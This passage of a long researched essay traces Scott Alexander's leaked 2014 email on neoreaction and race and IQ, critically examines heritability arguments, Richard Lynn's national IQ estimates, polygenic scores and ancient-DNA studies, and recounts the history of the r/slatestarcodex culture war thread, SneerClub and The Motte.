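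In the rest of the email, he explained why he spent time on neoreactionaries. He called their output a stream of garbage with "occasional nuggets of absolute gold", and said he could ignore the garbage. He thought it would be stupid to become one of them. He wanted them to drop monarchy, feudalism, the Cathedral and traditional gender roles, and to keep their criticisms of class and social justice. He also wanted to spread the parts he thought were right, and believed the best way to do that was to criticise the rest. He admitted to a selfish motive as well, since posts about neoreaction or gender brought his blog about five times as many hits as anything else.

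He defended open discussion, but he also described downvoting a neoreactionary's comment on LessWrong that he thought "correct and important". He did not want it on the site because it might hurt the forum's reputation.

The most detailed hostile reading of the email is *The Scott Alexander Email*, a line-by-line analysis by the pseudonymous critic segyges. segyges concluded that Alexander thought Black Americans were probably less intelligent for genetic reasons, and that he considered this the most important thing neoreactionaries had to say. The email comes close to supporting the first conclusion. The link about the IQ gap leaves little doubt about what Alexander meant by "HBD", although "partially" and "or at least" make his claim weaker than the paraphrase.

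Other parts of the commentary go too far. Alexander mentioned Yarvin's theory that modern poetry is bad because universities expanded, and segyges suggested that the real target was Black students. Nothing in the email supports that. segyges also pointed out that Alexander called a tenfold rise in crime "REALLY IMPORTANT" four months after publishing a rebuttal of that statistic. segyges thought that Alexander was either lying or had something wrong with him. It is at least as likely that Alexander had changed his mind, since he added his note that this part of the rebuttal was weak a few weeks after the email.

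Brennan said he released the email because Alexander was accusing a *New York Times* reporter of dishonesty. The newspaper had written that Alexander aligned himself with Murray in one post. Alexander replied in *Statement on New York Times Article* that he had agreed with Murray only about giving poor people a basic income, and referred to Murray's "offensive views on race". He was right about the post, but he did not say what he believed about race and IQ. Many readers would have assumed that he rejected Murray's view, but the email suggests that in 2014 he thought something close to it was probably right in part.

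Alexander does not seem to have addressed the email in public since. One critic, Kiera Havens, wrote that he had posted a categorical denial on another of his websites, but a philosopher who later wrote about the email looked for a denial and found none. The philosopher then asked Alexander whether the email was authentic, and he declined to comment. The email is probably genuine. It is good evidence of what he thought in 2014 but weaker evidence of what he thinks now.

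### What heritability can show

The long post that Alexander sent Brennan opens with the common hereditarian argument that, because intelligence is highly heritable within populations, the default assumption should be that the gap between Black and white Americans is highly heritable too.

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait within one population that is associated with genetic differences between its members. It can change when the population's environment changes.

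A plant example, of a kind the geneticist Richard Lewontin made famous, shows why the argument fails. A gardener grows five plants in each of two plots and measures them.

| Plot | Heights (cm) | Average (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90, 95, 100, 105, 110 | 100 |
| B | 75, 80, 85, 90, 95 | 85 |

Suppose the gardener sowed the same five varieties in both plots, but the soil in plot B lacks nitrogen, which makes every plant there 15 cm shorter. The soil is uniform within each plot, so all the variation in height within a plot is genetic and heritability there is 100%. The 15 cm gap between the plots is still entirely due to soil.

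Suppose instead that both plots have the same good soil, and the gardener sowed shorter varieties in plot B. Heritability is again 100% in each plot, but the gap is now entirely genetic. Every measurement in the table stays the same. Nobody could tell the two cases apart without sowing seed from one plot in the other, and researchers cannot do the equivalent experiment with people.

Hereditarians have a better argument, developed by the psychologist Arthur Jensen. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points. If heritability is 80%, the environment accounts for 20% of the variance, and the standard deviation of its effects is 15 × √0.2, or about 6.7 points. For a 15-point gap to be purely environmental, the average Black American's environment would have to be 2.2 standard deviations worse for IQ than the average white American's, and worse than that of about 99% of white Americans. Jensen's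 supporters find that implausible. If heritability is 50%, the required difference is 1.4 standard deviations, which is still large.

This argument works only if the environmental causes of the gap also vary within each group. In the first garden, the environment was the same throughout each plot, and the difference in environment between the plots produced the whole gap. Test scores also rose greatly in many countries during the twentieth century (the Flynn effect), and genes cannot change that fast. So large gaps caused by environment do occur between whole populations, even where heritability within each population is high.

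### Alexander on Richard Lynn

In January 2025 Alexander took up the subject publicly in an Astral Codex Ten post about Richard Lynn, a British psychologist who had tried to estimate the average IQ of every country. One set of estimates ranged from 60 in Malawi to 108 in Singapore. Many people find the low figures racist and absurd, and Alexander tried to answer both complaints.

His answer to the charge of racism ran roughly as follows:

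1. White Americans have an average IQ of 100, and Black Americans 85.
2. If genes caused the whole gap, Africans should average about 85 as well, since their genes are similar to those of Black Americans.
3. If the environment caused it, people in much worse conditions should score well below 85. In Malawi some children still starve, parasitic worms infect 30% of the population, and only 40% of students finish eighth grade.
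4. Lynn's figure for Malawi is 60, which is 25 points below the Black American average.
5. The environment must therefore matter a great deal, and better food, health care and schools would probably raise scores.

Alexander said this did not rule out a genetic contribution to the gap, and reported that Murray put that contribution at about half. Conversely, he wrote that if Malawi's true average IQ were in the 80s, the environmental explanation would fail and "we should insist on a genetic one".

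The reverse argument does not work, because the American gap might have environmental causes specific to the United States, such as segregation and its effects, and a Malawian average of 82 would not rule them out. The argument also depends heavily on Lynn's numbers.

### What is wrong with Lynn's data

Nobody had given good IQ tests to a representative sample of Malawians. Alexander acknowledged that Lynn often extrapolated from the results of a test that resembled an IQ test, given to an unrepresentative group related to the population he wanted to measure.

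Some of the results were wrong. A commenter on *Jelte Wicherts lays down the stats on IQ* (2010), a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, quoted a paper that left out Lynn's figure for Equatorial Guinea because it came from intellectually disabled children in Spain.

The estimated averages also depend on which samples are included. Wicherts, a Dutch psychologist, put the average IQ for sub-Saharan Africa at about 82, whereas Lynn had put it at 70. Alexander had known of this difference for years, having copied out a passage about it in Slate Star Codex's *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy Of "Hive Mind"*. According to that passage, Wicherts's figure was higher partly because he left out students from families with nutrition problems. Leaving out malnourished children overstates a poor country's average, while including whatever data turn up can understate it. But if 82 is nearer the truth,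 Alexander's reverse argument would count against the environmental explanation he was offering as reassurance.

Lynn's national IQ estimates still have defenders. In *National IQs Are Valid*, the pseudonymous hereditarian blogger Cremieux argues that the estimates are meaningful and that other researchers can replicate them. In *National IQs (Probably) Aren't Valid* (2025), Lyman Stone, who studies population, conceded that Cremieux knew far more about psychometrics than he did, but still called the estimates neither robust nor reliable. He thought Cremieux was answering old criticisms of Lynn's first book and not the more interesting ones.

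Alexander thought that arguments about Lynn's methods were by then only of historical interest, because other sources gave similar results. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Lynn And IQ*, he cited World Bank figures on learning and a newer set of IQ estimates that raised Malawi's from 60 to 66. He acknowledged that people close to Lynn had produced the new set. They had also used development and GDP to help estimate IQ, so their figures are not independent evidence that poor countries have low IQs. The World Bank figures are better evidence, but they show that children in poor countries do badly on school tests, which hardly anyone disputes.

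A reader, Bob Jacobs, objected that Alexander's mention of Lynn's "personal racist opinions" was too mild. Lynn had described himself as a racist and had edited *Mankind Quarterly*, a journal whose founders included a Nazi Party member who had mentored Josef Mengele. Alexander disputed none of this. The rationalist habit of judging a claim apart from its speaker works badly here, because Lynn chose which samples to count and most readers could not check his choices. His motives were therefore relevant to whether they should trust the result.

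### What an IQ of 60 means

The second complaint about Lynn was that Malawians are obviously not intellectually disabled. In his answer, Alexander relied on Emil Kirkegaard, another hereditarian blogger. Most people's idea of a very low IQ comes from meeting people with Down's syndrome, fetal alcohol syndrome or severe autism, which also affect speech, movement or emotional control. Alexander wrote that someone with an IQ of 60 and no such condition will seem normal and can do simple jobs.

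Readers soon pointed out that he had left out schooling as an explanation, and he added it within minutes. He later estimated how much each of four explanations contributed to the mismatch between the scores and common sense.

| Explanation | Alexander's estimate |
|---|---|
| Lynn's data or analysis were bad | 5% |
| The tests had an obvious cultural bias, such as questions on English vocabulary for people who did not speak English | 5% |
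| IQ predicts less than usual among people with very little education | 40% |
| People misjudge low IQ because those they know who have it also have developmental disorders | 50% |

One commenter had lived for 18 months in a country with an estimated average IQ of about 70. Most of the neighbours could not read and had never attended school, but they seemed no less intelligent than people in the United States. The commenter remembered helping an older woman make sense of a black-and-white photograph by pointing out where the arm joined the body. Someone with no practice at reading pictures will do badly on a test of abstract patterns, even if it contains no words.

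A reader with experience of intellectual disability disputed the largest item in the table. The reader thought that cognitive problems accounted for 90% of disabled people's difficulty in communicating, and that an IQ of 60 was a severe handicap. Alexander answered with cases from a Human Rights Watch report on criminal defendants with very low IQs, one of whom had hidden his disability from his lawyers. He warned that defence lawyers have an incentive to exaggerate a client's disability, so the cases are weak evidence.

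Stone's objections were the strongest. Between 60% and 80% of Malawians are subsistence farmers, who have to decide which seed to plant where and when to use fertiliser. Economists often find that they make these decisions very well. Stone did not believe people with a true IQ of 60 could run a farm. He also pointed out that an average of 60 implies many people far below it. With the usual standard deviation of 15, about 16% of the population would be below 45 and about 2% below 30. Stone said that people in that range often cannot speak.

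Alexander said the second point gave him the most pause. He replied that IQ stops being a good guide to practical skills below some level, and that people can do impressive things when the task is concrete and their culture has taught it to them. This reply concedes most of what the critics wanted. Comparing two groups on a test makes sense only if the test measures the same ability in both, a condition psychologists call measurement invariance. If a score of 60 means different things in Malawi and Massachusetts, the 40-point difference in scores does not show an equally large difference in intelligence.

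Another reader, Harzerkatze, objected that "Black" covers populations whose common ancestors lived much further back than those of white people, so Africans and Black Americans need not have similar genes for any trait. Alexander agreed that his wording had been misleading but thought his conclusion still held. He assumed that Black Americans have about 20% white ancestry and that genes explain the entire gap in scores. A Black American average of 85 would then imply an African average of about 81, since 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 81 is roughly 85. Lynn's figures are well below that, so if they are even roughly right, the environment must be lowering African scores. The calculation does not show whether genes contribute to the American gap.

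### Polygenic scores

Since heritability cannot settle that question, hereditarians have turned to DNA. A polygenic score adds up the small statistical associations between a trait and many genetic variants, with each variant's estimated effect multiplied by the number of copies a person has (zero, one or two). It seems natural to compare the average scores of racial groups.

The comparison is unreliable, partly because most of the variants in a score are only markers: they have no effect themselves, but people who carry them tend to carry a causal variant nearby. How closely markers and causal variants go together differs between populations with different histories. A marker that works well in Europeans, who have supplied most of the data, may predict little in Africans, and a European study can miss variants that matter only in Africa.

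The estimated effects of genetic variants can also include the effects of environment. Suppose a variant that has no effect on test scores is more common in regions with good schools. Researchers who don't correct for this will wrongly conclude that the variant raises scores. The error for one variant is tiny, but a genetic score includes thousands. If 1,000 variants are each wrongly estimated to add 0.05 IQ points per copy, and people in one group carry an average of 0.1 more copies of each, the score will show a false genetic advantage of 5 points for that group. Comparing siblings removes much of this error, since siblings grow up in the same home and inherit their differences by chance, but it does not make a score developed from European data valid for Africans.

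Alexander misunderstood the units in an estimate by David Reich, a Harvard geneticist who studies ancient DNA. He had read that Reich put Europeans before farming two to three standard deviations below modern ones, and took this to mean a genetic IQ of 55 to 70. Stone told him that Reich meant standard deviations of the polygenic score, each of which corresponds to only three or four IQ points, giving a figure of about 90. The number of points is small because the score predicts IQ weakly. If the correlation between them is 0.25, a rise of one standard deviation in the score raises the predicted IQ by 0.25 × 15, or just under four points.

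### The ancient-DNA dispute and the evidence in 2026

Reich's group published the final version of this research in *Nature* in April 2026. Ali Akbari, Reich and colleagues analysed DNA from 15,836 people who had lived in West Eurasia, which includes Europe and the Middle East, and found hundreds of variants that natural selection had made more or less common over the past 10,000 years. They also reported that combinations of variants that predict performance on cognitive tests today had become more common. Anthropology.net's *Race Realism vs. 15,836 Ancient Genomes* (2026) describes how quickly hereditarians used the work. Nine days after the team released an early version in 2024, Kirkegaard wrote that hunter-gatherers had apparently been "much duller than the farmers".

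The political writer Richard Hanania went further in 2026, arguing that science had vindicated race science and that most serious scientists knew it. In August, Eric Turkheimer, a psychologist known for his work on the genetics of behaviour, replied in *Richard Hanania on Race and Intelligence* (Turkheimer 2026) that Hanania had no method. People in North Korea behave differently from people in the Dominican Republic, and people in San Francisco from people in Mobile, Alabama. Nobody thinks that genes explain all such differences, so a hereditarian needs a way to find out which ones they do explain. Showing that groups differ in both DNA and behaviour is not enough, because the genetic difference may not cause the behavioural one.

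Turkheimer credited the *Nature* paper's team with a new way to control for the fact that ancient remains from different periods come from different places. But he questioned what selection had acted on. The researchers applied scores for modern educational attainment to people who lived thousands of years before schools existed. Reich has himself warned that years of schooling are genetically linked to many other traits, and selection may have favoured one of those.

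Hereditarians also cannot use the paper by Akbari and colleagues to show that one living group has a genetic advantage over another. The researchers studied change over time in one part of the world. They did not compare West Eurasians with Africans or East Asians, and selection may have favoured the same traits elsewhere.

Hereditarians often cite Reich because he wrote in 2018 that many academics were "implausibly denying" the possibility of average genetic differences between populations. In the same article he criticised people who claimed, without evidence, to know what those differences were and that they matched racist stereotypes. He expected most current beliefs about these differences to prove wrong. Hanania responded by suggesting that Reich was too worried about his reputation to be honest. Turkheimer disagrees with Reich for a different reason. He doubts that DNA differences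 will ever explain the differences in behaviour, but he admits that neither of them can predict what science will find.

Other scientists reject race science outright. In November 2026 Jonathan Goodman of Cambridge and Rebecca Sear of Brunel University called it "fundamentally pseudoscience". They relied partly on Lewontin's 1972 finding that about 85% of human genetic variation lies within populations, 8% between populations of the same race, and 6% between races. The essay on Anthropology.net accepts their verdict but not all their reasoning. The statistician A. W. F. Edwards pointed out in 2003 that small differences at many places in the genome add up. A computer can therefore often identify the continent a person's ancestors came from.

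That does not support the traditional division into races. In 2002 Noah Rosenberg and colleagues ran a clustering program on DNA from 1,056 people in 52 populations, and the clusters largely matched the world's major regions. When they asked for a sixth group, the program separated out the Kalash, a small, isolated community in Pakistan. A test that can identify someone's ancestry reveals nothing about their intelligence.

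As of late 2026, these scientists still disagree about whether genetic differences in behaviour between populations are likely, and about how useful race is as a category. But nobody has measured a genetic contribution to the IQ gap between Black and white Americans, and the methods that hereditarians rely on cannot measure one. The evidence gives no good reason to believe the hereditarian claim that this contribution is substantial, though it does not prove that there is none.

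## The culture war thread on r/slatestarcodex, to February 2019

The moderators of r/slatestarcodex confined race and IQ, like every other subject that made people angry, to one weekly thread. Posts about these subjects got the strongest reactions and had begun to take over the subreddit. With a separate thread, people who had come to read about psychiatry would not have to see them.

The thread lasted about three years. Alexander was only an honorary moderator and admitted that he rarely read it, but the thread became one of the main things people held against him.

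### Why the thread grew

Many moderators on Reddit had the same problem. *Political Discussion is Abundant in Non-political Subreddits (and Less Toxic)* (2021) estimated that about 49% of political discussion on the site took place in communities that were not about politics. Some moderators chose the same solution. *Subreddit R/unpopularopinion* (2019) describes a forum for unpopular views where a weekly political "megathread" usually stayed at the top of the front page. The moderators told users that Reddit had plenty of other places for politics, but people kept bringing it up. Users joined the megathread even though many of the opinions in it were not unpopular.

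According to Slate Star Codex's *RIP Culture War Thread*, the rule worked as the moderators wanted for the rest of r/slatestarcodex, and most of the subreddit went back to cognitive science, medicine and other less divisive subjects. The thread itself became unexpectedly popular. It began to draw thousands of comments a week, some from Reddit users who had never heard of the blog, and it developed its own norms and membership.

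Before the rule, someone who wanted to argue about immigration had to wait for a suitable post and then put up with readers who wanted to talk about something else. The weekly thread gave that person a permanent place to argue and an audience that had chosen to be there. This probably explains much of the growth, although Alexander did not offer an explanation.

The moderators may also have made the arguments harsher by moving politics into its own thread. The 2021 study found that political conversations were less toxic in non-political communities than in political ones, even between supporters of opposing parties. The thread was in effect a political community inside a non-political one.

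By early 2019 the thread received perhaps 4,000 or 5,000 comments a week, compared with a little over 2,000 on Alexander's blog, which it had grown out of. Hardly anyone could read that much, so people judged the thread by the part they happened to see.

### Moderation and the "quality contributions"

Six volunteers moderated the subreddit. They removed spam, racial slurs, abuse and low-effort trolling, and their rules required users to try to understand and convince one another instead of shouting or shaming. A user who followed those rules could argue for almost any conclusion.

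One of the moderators, baj2235, also compiled a list of "quality contributions", the best comments from recent threads. Alexander's examples of discussions there include the socialist case for and against open borders, carbon taxes in Washington state, and a comparison between the medieval Rule of St Benedict and modern codes of conduct. One participant called the list essential reading every week, and another wanted to turn the comments into a book or a wiki.

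Alexander quoted nine participants who valued the thread, several of whom conceded most of the criticisms. One argued that the thread should be compared with ordinary political discussion online, which often ends in echo chambers or flame wars. Another said they had learned about their opponents' beliefs from the thread and had passed this on to several dozen young people who supported social justice politics.

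The list, a moderator's selection of the thread's best comments, probably affected how people saw the thread. Alexander seldom read the thread itself, but he wrote that he had benefited from the list and from a weekly roundup of social science research, so some of what he knew about the thread came from the list. Many of his critics knew the thread through other people's selections of its worst comments.

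### What Alexander's survey found

Alexander's reader survey, which asked about the thread, received 8,171 responses (Alexander 2019, *SSC Survey Results 2019*). The figures below cover only respondents who said they took part in the thread.

| Answer | Share of thread participants |
|---|---|
| Left of centre | 51% |
| Right of centre | 49% |
| At least somewhat favourable to Trump | 14% |
| Against homosexuality | 13% |
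| Opposed to using trans people's preferred pronouns | 9% |
| Alt-right | 7% |
| Neo-Nazi | one person |

Democrats outnumbered Republicans by slightly less than two to one. Alexander compared this with a Gallup poll in which 34% of Americans identified as Democrats and 25% as Republicans. He also pointed out that about 40% of the public approved of Trump, a far higher share than in the thread.

The blog's other readers are a better comparison than the American public, because the difference shows what kind of reader the thread attracted. About 7.8% of all survey respondents rated Trump 4 or 5 on a scale from 1 to 5, according to figures one reader copied out. If those count as favourable ratings, people in the thread were nearly twice as likely to favour Trump as survey respondents overall. Trump's opponents outnumbered his supporters by almost five to one in the thread and by more than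 ten to one in the whole survey.

Few people in the thread called themselves conservatives. Those on the right were more likely to choose "libertarian" or "neoreactionary". Alexander's text gives no percentage for neoreactionaries, and the wording of the question would have inflated it. The survey offered that label to people who wanted a country more like Singapore, with prosperity, technology and stability "more important than democratic process". Somebody who admired Singapore and had never heard of Curtis Yarvin could have picked it, so the result is not comparable with the 28 neoreactionaries in the 2016 LessWrong survey.

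Some of Alexander's critics had told him that the thread consisted entirely of homophobic, transphobic neo-Nazis. The survey is good evidence against that claim, but much weaker evidence about what a reader would have seen in the thread.

### People, comments and votes

*Please Take The 2019 SSC Survey* invited only people who had read at least one post on the blog before 27 December 2018, so it missed users who had come from elsewhere on Reddit and never read the blog. Nobody knows how many of these users there were or how they voted.

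The survey also gave equal weight to someone who commented once a month and someone who commented fifty times a week. If each participant on the right had written twice as many comments as each participant on the left, about two thirds of the comments would have come from the right, and Alexander's figures would have been the same.

People who comment a lot often differ from those who don't. *The Distorting Prism of Social Media* (Kim, Guess and colleagues, 2021) found that frequent commenters on Facebook were more likely to be interested in politics. A critic of the thread cited an analysis of the 2018 Slate Star Codex survey in which right-wing readers outnumbered left-wing ones among frequent commenters. That analysis covered comments on the blog, but the critic said that people generally considered the subreddit to be further right.

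After somebody challenged him to show that the thread was not right-wing, Alexander picked ten comments at random and judged four to be neutral, three left-wing and three right-wing. Ten comments are far too few to settle the question. The 95% confidence interval for the share of right-wing comments runs from about 7% to 65%, so they could have been a small minority or a majority of the thread. To estimate the share to within five percentage points, he would have needed to classify about 320 comments, less than a tenth of what the thread produced in a week.

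He made another count when somebody accused the thread of blatant bias against transgender people. In three weeks of threads he found five references to the word "transgender", none of them hostile. That number is strangely low, given that people wrote thousands of comments a week and regularly discussed gender. His search may have missed most of the relevant comments, because people who argue about the subject often use other words, such as "trans".

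The most detailed criticism by former participants is in the replies to *De-sneering my life*, a February 2019 blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. One former participant, who had spent more than two years in the thread arguing against white nationalists, wrote that readers heavily upvoted comments in favour of ethnically pure states and downvoted the replies to them. This commenter thought Alexander's random sample was bound to look harmless because most comments say very little, and that a fair test would have sampled only comments that gave an opinion on race or Trump.

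This participant also said that over time other liberals left because they had better things to do, so those who remained were more outnumbered and had more reason to leave. Another former user said that the same arguments kept coming up and that, once other liberals had left, it "just felt like arguing against a waterfall".

A third said that the same people cited the same studies every week, and complained that the rules forbade calling anyone a white nationalist, even someone who had said in an earlier thread that race mixing should be illegal. The norm of judging arguments apart from who made them helped such people, because each week they could present their case as if they had no larger aim.

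Other readers disagreed. One thought the thread leaned left. Aaronson read it for some hours and found appalling comments, but about half the time he also found people calmly arguing against them. He wondered whether some readers sought out whatever would upset them and skipped the rest. Alexander suspected that most people who complained to him were Bay Area liberals who had never before been anywhere with many right-wingers. He added that what people saw might depend on whether they sorted comments by score, date or controversy.

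These accounts conflict less than either side thought. A thread with equal numbers of people on the left and right can still have mostly right-wing comments near the top if those on the right write and vote more. The former participants were a self-selected group, and the critic who posted links to bad comments admitted to cherry-picking them. But several people independently described liberals giving up and leaving, and a single survey of those who remained could not have detected their departure. The thread's most visible comments on race probably leaned right, though nobody seems to have measured this properly.

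### SneerClub

Some of those who left joined SneerClub, a subreddit for mocking rationalists. It began as an offshoot of a forum that made fun of bad philosophy, where, according to a member quoted in *r/SneerClub archives*, too many posts were about rationalists. Its founders took the name from a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky about online clubs of people who enjoy picking on chosen targets. By February 2019 it had more than 2,000 readers.

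The early members mostly laughed at Yudkowsky's philosophy and his predictions about AI. As Slate Star Codex became more popular, they turned to Alexander and the culture war thread, which gave them a constant supply of new material. In an older discussion, also preserved in *r/SneerClub archives*, members noticed more and more former fans of the blog arriving. One still believed in the rationalists' stated goals and wanted to learn what had gone wrong. Another said that opinion in rationalist discussions ranged mostly "from Nazi to Nazi-curious", a claim that Alexander's survey contradicts.

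Aaronson was also one of SneerClub's targets, and for a long time he read it compulsively. He regarded its members as bullies who acted in bad faith on principle. A former Slate Star Codex reader replied that this described the moderators and older members, but that most of the newer ones were just fed up with the culture war thread. Another person later apologised to Aaronson for having subscribed to SneerClub, and said they had admired him all along.

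Alexander therefore faced some critics who wanted to humiliate him and, in the same place, others who wanted him to admit that the thread was as bad as they had found it.

### How the thread closed

Alexander described a campaign against him in which strangers sent him messages calling him a Nazi and told people who shared his posts that they were promoting a Nazi site. When his light-hearted post about mathematics and eating corn reached the front page of a mathematics subreddit, the discussion turned into an argument about whether anyone should link to his blog. Alexander is Jewish, lost distant relatives in the Holocaust and usually votes for Democrats.

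Some people posted Scott Alexander's real name, which later became the subject of his dispute with *The New York Times*. Others wrote to his friends and urged them to end the friendship. Someone offered money for information that would discredit him, and one person called the clinic where he worked, pretended to be a patient and tried to get him fired.

He left out names and links to avoid encouraging the people responsible, and acknowledged that this made his story harder to prove. He also wrote that some of the hostility came from his own "bad opinions" and bad judgment. But the thread came up more often as he grew more careful in his own writing. After it closed, someone on SneerClub posted a declaration of victory, which he took to confirm that the thread had been one of the main causes of the hostility.

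He did not lose his job, his friends or his readers over this, but it gave him what he called a nervous breakdown, and he avoided almost all human contact for a couple of weeks. Around the same time, several friends advised him to drop the thread, partly because they were suffering socially for knowing him. Aaronson was among those who told him to separate it from his name.

AI safety was also part of his reasoning. People had threatened to use his reputation to discredit the communities he belonged to and the causes he cared about most. He had also come to think that his blog could do important work on AI, effective charity and the reform of science, and that this would be harder during a harassment campaign. He did not name any project that had suffered, so this is evidence of his fears, not of damage to the field.

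Around October 2018, Scott Alexander asked some of the moderators whether the thread could move to a forum with no connection to Slate Star Codex. The first few he asked liked the idea, and some had experienced similar harassment. One of them taught at a college and never took part in the thread, but thought his job was at risk as long as the subreddit hosted it. The moderators who worked most closely on the thread were strongly opposed. They argued that most of its comments were harmless, that people could not have these conversations elsewhere, and that giving in would reward the harassers.

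Nine moderators and other people with a stake in the subreddit voted five to four to close the thread. They took three months to settle the details, and the thread closed in February 2019. ZorbaTHut, cjet79 and baj2235, who had wanted to keep it, opened a new subreddit called The Motte. After a week its top post had 4,243 comments. A participant later wrote in *Thought this would be useful*, a discussion on The Motte's site, that under the compromise political discussion had to be several steps away from Alexander's identity.

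### The argument about reputation

Alexander thought his experience explained why CNN, NPR, *The Atlantic* and many other news organisations had closed their comment sections. *The New York Times* said it lacked the resources to moderate comments on every controversial article. He doubted this because r/slatestarcodex had found six good moderators without paying them. He thought spam and slurs were easy to delete, and that the trouble came from the remaining commenters, some of whom argued politely for conclusions most readers found appalling.

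Alexander imagined a commenter who wants society to accept paedophilia and posts a long, civil manifesto under every article about sexual minorities. A moderator who judges only manners has no reason to delete it, and the newspaper's enemies quote it everywhere. Even if such comments make up 1% of the total, they become all that outsiders hear about the comment section, and eventually all they associate with the newspaper. If the newspaper bans the manifesto, its enemies will move on to the next most offensive opinion. He thought this would continue until only praise for the leadership was left.

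The first part of this argument is convincing. In a thread with 4,000 comments a week, 1% is 40 comments, enough for members of a hostile forum to post five or six a day without repeats. The dispute over the corn post also shows that some people had heard nothing else about Alexander's blog.

But the 1% figure does not address the complaint of former participants, who objected not only that moderators failed to delete the racist comments but also that other users upvoted them. A reader might upvote a comment for its clarity while rejecting its conclusion, as some people did on LessWrong. But if readers did this week after week for only one side, an outsider could reasonably take the votes as a sign of what the community liked.

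Critics also held that hosts are responsible for what they tolerate. Aaronson had pointed out that nobody suspects the executives of Reddit or YouTube of secretly agreeing with every racist comment on their sites. One of his readers replied that those companies run platforms, whereas r/slatestarcodex was a community, and people should expect more of a community. The reader had a point, because the subreddit used the blog's name, wrote its own rules and picked out comments for praise. Its moderators had decided to prohibit slurs but allow polite arguments for an ethnostate.

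Banning one opinion also doesn't force a host to ban the next. Alexander banned the term "human biodiversity" from his own comment section in 2017, and people kept disagreeing there about nearly everything else. His critics might have kept asking for more bans, but he could have refused.

Another reader of Aaronson's blog, who had enjoyed the thread, found the former participants' stories worrying. This reader had assumed that debates with white nationalists were about the facts of genetics, but now thought they were about values, since someone who cares more about social stability than equality might still want an ethnostate after losing every argument about IQ. The reader asked whether rationalist forums would have to choose between removing white nationalists and scaring away liberals.

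Alexander was angrier with his critics, including friends in the rationalist community, than with anyone in the thread. He advertised The Motte as "a final middle-finger" to the people who had killed the thread, and hoped the dispute would make it famous. One critic objected that he was trying to enlarge the community while giving up on reining in its worst members.

Aaronson thought moving the thread made sense whichever side was right about it. If the thread was valuable, it would be just as valuable under another name, and if it was full of white nationalists, Alexander should not want his name on it. This argument holds only if outsiders accept the separation, and a SneerClub member later called The Motte a "neonazi training center" and said that Slate Star Codex was responsible for it.

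## The Motte and other successor forums since 2019

r/TheMotte kept the weekly thread and several of the moderators from r/slatestarcodex. Within a week the thread was about as busy as it had been there, so the closure had moved the discussion without shrinking it. The moderators no longer had to worry about Alexander's reputation, but Reddit could still delete comments or close the forum.

The Motte's name comes from the "motte-and-bailey", a dishonest way of arguing described by the philosopher Nicholas Shackel. In a medieval castle, people lived in the bailey, a comfortable but poorly defended yard, and retreated to a cramped tower on the motte when enemies came. Similarly, someone may claim that astrology works, retreat under challenge to the claim that the sun and moon affect human life, and return to horoscopes once the critic leaves. The moderators of r/TheMotte told users in the sidebar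 to always stay inside their defensible territory, even when nobody was pressing them.

### How the rules fit together

The moderators of The Motte post the rules at the top of each weekly thread. People may discuss the culture war there but may not "wage" it, which includes shaming opponents, recruiting for a cause and posting links just to show how awful the other side is. Four rules do most of the work:

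- **Speak plainly.** Users should avoid sarcasm and state their objections openly. Nobody can answer a hint, because its author can always deny it.
- **Be charitable.** Users should not paraphrase opponents unflatteringly, or credit them with a conclusion they never stated, even if it seems to follow from what they wrote.
- **Do not build consensus.** "We all know immigration has failed" breaks this rule, but "I think immigration has failed, and here is why" does not.
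- **Write as if everyone is reading.** Someone who writes about Muslims should imagine a Muslim reader and want that reader to reply.

These rules depend on one another. People with unpopular views speak plainly only if they expect a fair reading, and a minority stays only if the majority does not treat its own opinions as settled. Users must also provide evidence in proportion to how partisan and inflammatory their claims are.

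Speaking plainly can conflict with writing for everyone, however. Someone who says plainly that women should not vote is unlikely to make women feel included, however polite the wording. The moderators seem to have favoured plain speech in such cases, since users later remembered posts about whether women were sentient.

The moderators also continued to reward good comments by listing them as quality contributions, which users could nominate with the report button. Yassine Meskhout, a public defender who became a moderator, wrote in *Motte & Grateful* (2022) that rewarding good comments was as important as the bans, and that the moderators took care to pick comments they disagreed with. He had dreaded writing since college, and credited the forum's critics with teaching him to write. He also thought the forum was naturally resistant to trolls, because users answered a provocation with long,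 sincere essays and kept discussing it for weeks, and few trolls could keep up the act that long.

### The forums that split off

In 2024 a user asked why there were so many offshoots if Alexander's readers were supposed to be good at disagreeing. A participant answered on The Motte that most of the splits were not directly about politics.

r/CultureWarRoundup was friendlier to right-wing views, but according to this participant its founders mainly disagreed with r/TheMotte about how people should argue. One person who used both forums went there "to say the mean things I can't say on here".

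r/theschism was an openly political split. It followed arguments over Kyle Rittenhouse, a teenager who shot three people, two of them fatally, during unrest in Wisconsin in August 2020. The participant called it a naive experiment.

Data Secrets Lox, whose name is an anagram of Slate Star Codex, began in the summer of 2020, after Alexander had taken his blog offline. Most of its founders had talked in the blog's open threads and had lost their place to talk. Some had no Reddit account and did not want one. The founders allowed culture war topics but did not create the forum for that purpose.

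A split over manners can also divide people by politics. If the people who wanted to be ruder were mostly on the right, r/CultureWarRoundup would have ended up further right without anyone intending it. The new forum may also have helped r/TheMotte by giving people somewhere else to be rude.

### Leaving Reddit

By 2022 the moderators had decided that Reddit was a threat to the forum. *Community fission*, Reagle's class notes on communities that left Reddit, quotes ZorbaTHut's explanation that the site had become "increasingly hostile" and had just removed a comment about the meaning of different kinds of parentheses. Antisemites put three pairs of parentheses around a name to mark someone as Jewish. A comment explaining the practice has to show the same symbols, and Reddit's staff may not have distinguished between explaining it and using it. ZorbaTHut wrote that on their own site the moderators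 would answer to nobody less powerful than a government.

Reddit had not banned the forum, so the moderators were acting on what they expected Reddit to do. Some users were relieved for cruder reasons. One celebrated on The Motte's new site by typing several slurs, complained that most websites punish people for merely mentioning such words, and added that they did not plan to use them.

The moderators considered several software packages. They lacked the resources to build their own, so they adapted the code of rDrama, a site where exiles from another Reddit forum go to mock people. The new site opened in September 2022. At first, many people who tried to register got an error message meant for spammers, and ZorbaTHut took the site down several times while trying to fix the problem.

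Users made dozens of requests in a launch thread on The Motte. Several wanted to post comments longer than 10,000 characters. One asked the developers to hide each comment's score for the first 24 hours, as r/TheMotte had done, because visible scores might encourage people to pile on to unpopular opinions. Cloudflare, which protects websites from attack, had just dropped Kiwi Farms, a forum notorious for harassment, and other users, worried about hosting, asked what would happen if a company dropped The Motte. A volunteer replied that the site ran on a standard setup that many providers offered, and that the database had automatic backups. ZorbaTHut confirmed that the backups existed but had not tested them.

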